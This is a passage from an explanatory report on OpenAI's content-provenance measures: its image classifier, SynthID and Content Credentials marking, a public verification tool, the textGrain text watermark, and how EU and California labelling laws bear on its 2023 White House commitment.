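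The objection applies less to OpenAI's images than to cameras and editing software. The White House commitment doesn't require a mark to identify the user, and OpenAI's verification tool doesn't reveal who made a picture. C2PA's harder problem is that the filmmaker could have protected herself by stripping the credentials, but being strippable also makes them unreliable for AI images. If C2PA makes lost manifests recoverable, it will need to ensure that people in her position can still remove their names permanently.

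## Detection tools and watermarks, from 2024 to 2026

Content Credentials can't identify a file that has lost them, so OpenAI needed other ways to recognise its own output. It announced the first, a detection classifier for images, on the day it joined the steering committee.

### The DALL-E 3 classifier

OpenAI's classifier estimated how likely it was that DALL-E 3 had made an image. In May 2024 OpenAI invited research labs and research-oriented journalism non-profits to apply for access and to study where the tool failed. In OpenAI's internal tests, an early version identified about 98% of DALL-E 3 images and wrongly flagged less than about 0.5% of images that were not AI-generated. Compression, cropping and changes in saturation made little difference, but some other edits reduced its accuracy. The classifier also flagged 5% to 10% of images from other AI models.

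Even with rates that look this good, the chance that a flag is correct depends on the share of checked images that came from DALL-E 3. Suppose a platform checked a million images, of which 10,000 came from DALL-E 3.

| Source of image | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 10,000 | 98% | 9,800 |
| Other AI models | 100,000 | 5–10% | 5,000–10,000 |
| Not AI | 890,000 | 0.5% | 4,450 |

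The platform would get 9,800 correct flags and between 9,450 and 14,450 wrong ones, so only about 40% to 51% of the flags would be correct. The mix of images is hypothetical, and 0.5% is the upper end of OpenAI's figure. But even if the classifier never flagged an image that wasn't AI-generated, only about 49% to 66% of the flags would be correct, because it would still flag some images from other models.

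A platform that only wanted to know whether an image was AI-generated could count the flags on other models' images as correct. About 77% to 82% of all flags would then be right, but the classifier would find fewer than one in five of the AI images.

OpenAI had good reason to treat the classifier as a research tool, but its caution meant the public had to wait until May 2026 for an OpenAI tool to check images.

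### From Voice Engine to SynthID

OpenAI's early watermarks covered only a few products. The first was the Voice Engine preview, and OpenAI later put visible marks on videos from the Sora app.

In April 2026 the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reported a watermark on images. On 19 May OpenAI announced that it was adding SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. It extended SynthID to supported audio on 31 July.

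An invisible watermark is hidden in detail that people don't notice. *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (Goedecke, 2026) gives a toy example in which a generator could make twenty particular pixels always share a colour. A detector given their locations checks whether the colours match. In most unmarked pictures they wouldn't, so a match is evidence of the watermark. A practical watermark needs a subtler pattern, spread widely enough that the detector can still find it after someone crops or compresses the picture.

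The SynthID pattern can outlast metadata because it is part of the picture. iGeeksBlog's *I tested OpenAI's image verification tool with ChatGPT and Gemini images* describes a ChatGPT portrait on which OpenAI's tool found SynthID but no Content Credentials. This is only one image, but the second signal is meant for such cases.

Watermarks carry less information than Content Credentials because the changes they make to content have to be too small to notice and still survive editing. Each extra detail, such as a date, takes up some of that limited room. In a sample result from OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance*, Content Credentials give the issuer, the model and the time of generation. The sample result for a detected SynthID watermark leaves the model and time blank, although the format has fields for both.

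This matters most for audio, which has SynthID but no Content Credentials. A listener may learn only that an OpenAI tool processed a recording. That is probably enough to meet the White House promise, which requires an identifier of the service or the model, but a signed record can provide much more information.

### The public verification tool

Anyone can upload a file to OpenAI's verification page, which began as a preview for images in May 2026. In July OpenAI added audio and an API that lets other companies build the same check into their software. The verification page now also reads Content Credentials in PDFs, according to OpenAI's help page from late November. API checks are free up to a limit. Newsrooms, fact-checkers and researchers can apply for a higher limit, but businesses that want to use the API for commercial fraud prevention cannot.

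The API checks an image for Content Credentials and SynthID separately and gives no overall verdict. For Content Credentials, it reports whether the image's manifest is trusted, valid, invalid or absent, and returns "detected" only if a trusted or valid manifest identifies OpenAI as the issuer and records that AI generated the content. Another company's manifest therefore produces "not detected", although the result can still show who issued it.

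Developers should check that a manifest is trusted, not only valid. Otherwise, a forger with a homemade certificate could get a "detected" result, unless OpenAI rejects such certificates in some other way. OpenAI says its public page looks for a trusted manifest.

A positive result doesn't show how much of the content AI made. In August, OpenAI told users that a positive result meant its tools had generated or exported the content. By late November, OpenAI said only that one of its tools had probably processed the content. The newer wording is more accurate, because somebody can upload a real photograph and ask ChatGPT for a small edit.

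A negative result doesn't show that a person made the file, and neither does a missing credential. The tool isn't designed to detect output from other companies' models, and its coverage of OpenAI's API output excludes some models that OpenAI plans to retire soon, including gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5. An audio clip may also be too short for the detector. OpenAI says clips of 10 to 60 seconds generally work best.

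The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* calls the restriction to OpenAI's own images a significant limitation, because many AI images come from tools whose makers have little incentive to mark them. The restriction does make the page less useful to someone with a suspicious picture. But each company promised the White House only a way to recognise its own output, and the page comes much closer to providing that than a classifier open to a few researchers does.

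### Audio and video without marks

OpenAI took much longer to mark ordinary audio than its work on Voice Engine might suggest. In early June 2026, its help page covered only images. The company announced marks on audio from ChatGPT and the API on 31 July, three years after its White House promise. OpenAI could have watermarked this audio earlier without announcing it, but users would have had no public OpenAI tool to check.

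| Output | Marks OpenAI reported | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Voice Engine preview | Audio watermark by May 2024 | No public detector announced with it |
| Other audio from ChatGPT and the API | SynthID from 31 July 2026 | No reported mark before that date |
| Sora app videos | Visible marks and Content Credentials | Some downloads lacked one or the other |
| Sora videos from the developer service | None | Apparently unmarked until the service closed on 24 September 2026 |

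The promise excluded the default voices of AI assistants, so it may not have covered much of ChatGPT's speech. That exception is harder to apply to API audio, which a developer can use in an advertisement or a fake phone call with no sign of an assistant.

The gap is clearer in video, because OpenAI was already attaching credentials to videos from the Sora app but didn't use this suitable method in the developer service. In November 2026, after the service had closed, OpenAI's help page still listed sora-2 as an exception to its coverage.

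### Text watermarking

The 2023 White House promise doesn't cover text, so OpenAI's work on text doesn't show whether it kept the promise. That work is useful mainly as a comparison, because the company held back a text watermark for years and then introduced one when the law required it.

OpenAI withdrew a classifier for AI-written text in 2023 because of its low accuracy, as *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) recounts. By August 2024 OpenAI had developed a text watermark but had not released it. The company called it highly accurate, even after local changes such as paraphrasing, but easy to defeat by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking the model to insert a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid.

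On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced textGrain, a watermark for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company planned to introduce it over the following weeks. API customers anywhere can turn it on, but OpenAI did not make it a global default.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. textGrain creates several adjusted sets of these probabilities, which average out to the original. A secret key selects one set, and the model uses it to pick the next token at random. A detector with the same key checks whether the text follows the key's pattern more often than chance would explain.

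OpenAI set its detector to mistakenly flag about 1% of unwatermarked passages. At that setting, it caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. Mathematical text was much harder to detect because it leaves less choice of wording. In a test across the EU's 24 official languages, detection at the standard strength ranged from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish.

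In *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues at Meta (2026) compared textGrain with their own watermark on an open model, Qwen3.5-9B. textGrain caught about 89% of 200-token answers at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That fell to about 67% with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft tokens for it to check. textGrain's own method for speculative decoding raised the figure to about 84%, but the model then accepted fewer of the drafted tokens.

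*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) analyzes mathematically when a watermark can still be detected after people edit a long text. It assumes that a share of about n^(−p) of the text's n tokens keep the watermark, and that the language model's uncertainty about the next token shrinks like n^(−q). Detection is possible in principle when p + q is below 1/2 for the basic version of textGrain, and when 2p + q is below 1 for an older scheme called Gumbel-max. If q is 0.4, p must be below 0.1 for textGrain but below 0.3 for Gumbel-max, so the older watermark can survive heavier editing. These limits describe very long texts and don't give a detection rate for an ordinary essay.

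Only approved research, academic and similar institutions can use OpenAI's text detector. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*, reports that former OpenAI researcher Scott Aaronson was "gratified" that the EU law had passed but "disappointed" by the lack of effective public detectors. OpenAI defends the restriction by citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. At a 1% false-positive rate, a school that checked 1,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about ten. That is a good reason not to use the detector to punish students, but keeping it private prevents most readers in the EU from benefiting from the watermark.

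### Marking becomes a legal duty

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, the legal duty behind OpenAI's text watermark, requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems that entered the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, while older ones had until 2 December. Under the amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026), the act also applies to companies outside the EU that offer AI systems there. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

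The European Commission published a more detailed transparency code on 10 June 2026. The code is voluntary. It has separate sections for companies that provide AI systems and those that use them (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). OpenAI announced its support the next day and has since signed. The code exempts computer code and passages shorter than 200 tokens from text watermarking, because detection works poorly on both.

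California's AI Transparency Act came into operation on 2 August 2026, after the state postponed it from January. According to Morgan Lewis (2026), it covers generative AI services that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. These services must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and provide a free public detection tool. State authorities can seek civil penalties, but private individuals can't sue under the act.

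According to Mayer Brown (2025), the hidden disclosure must give the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation or alteration, and a unique identifier, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable. Content Credentials fit these requirements well. A SynthID result without a model or date meets fewer of them, so OpenAI's audio may depend more on the feasibility exception.

California also requires the optional visible disclosure to be extremely difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. In August, OpenAI told users they could add a visible mark to an image by asking for one in the prompt. That gives users the option, but a mark in the corner of an image may be easy to crop out.

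A bill text published by Sidley extends the act to large online platforms, which would have provenance duties from 1 January 2027. These duties could help with missing labels that a generator can't fix by itself.

OpenAI has not linked all of its marks to these laws. In May 2026, it presented SynthID on images as a continuation of its provenance work since 2024. The link is stronger for audio, because OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) mentioned the expansion to audio alongside the company's support for the EU code. It appeared on the day OpenAI announced the audio marks, two days before the laws took effect. The EU had given older systems until December by then, so the timing fits California's deadline better, although OpenAI may have prepared for August before the EU settled its extension. The company did not say that either law caused the change.

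### Whether the laws ended the promise

The signatories meant the 2023 commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. California's act now covers most of the provenance commitment. It requires marks on images, video and audio, more identifying information than the commitment did, and a public checking tool. Article 50(2) overlaps with the commitment mainly on marking. Neither law requires a company to join C2PA or any other standards body, so the two laws don't fully replace the promise to work with industry peers.

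OpenAI could argue that the provenance commitment ended on 2 August 2026, but the argument isn't conclusive. The clause covers all eight commitments, and California's act doesn't deal with some of them, such as protecting models from theft. The companies made the promise to the federal government, which may have had federal regulation in mind. The clause doesn't name anyone to settle either question.

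Even if the promise ended that day, it was in force while OpenAI's API produced audio with no reported mark, and for most of the period in which developers could generate unmarked Sora videos.
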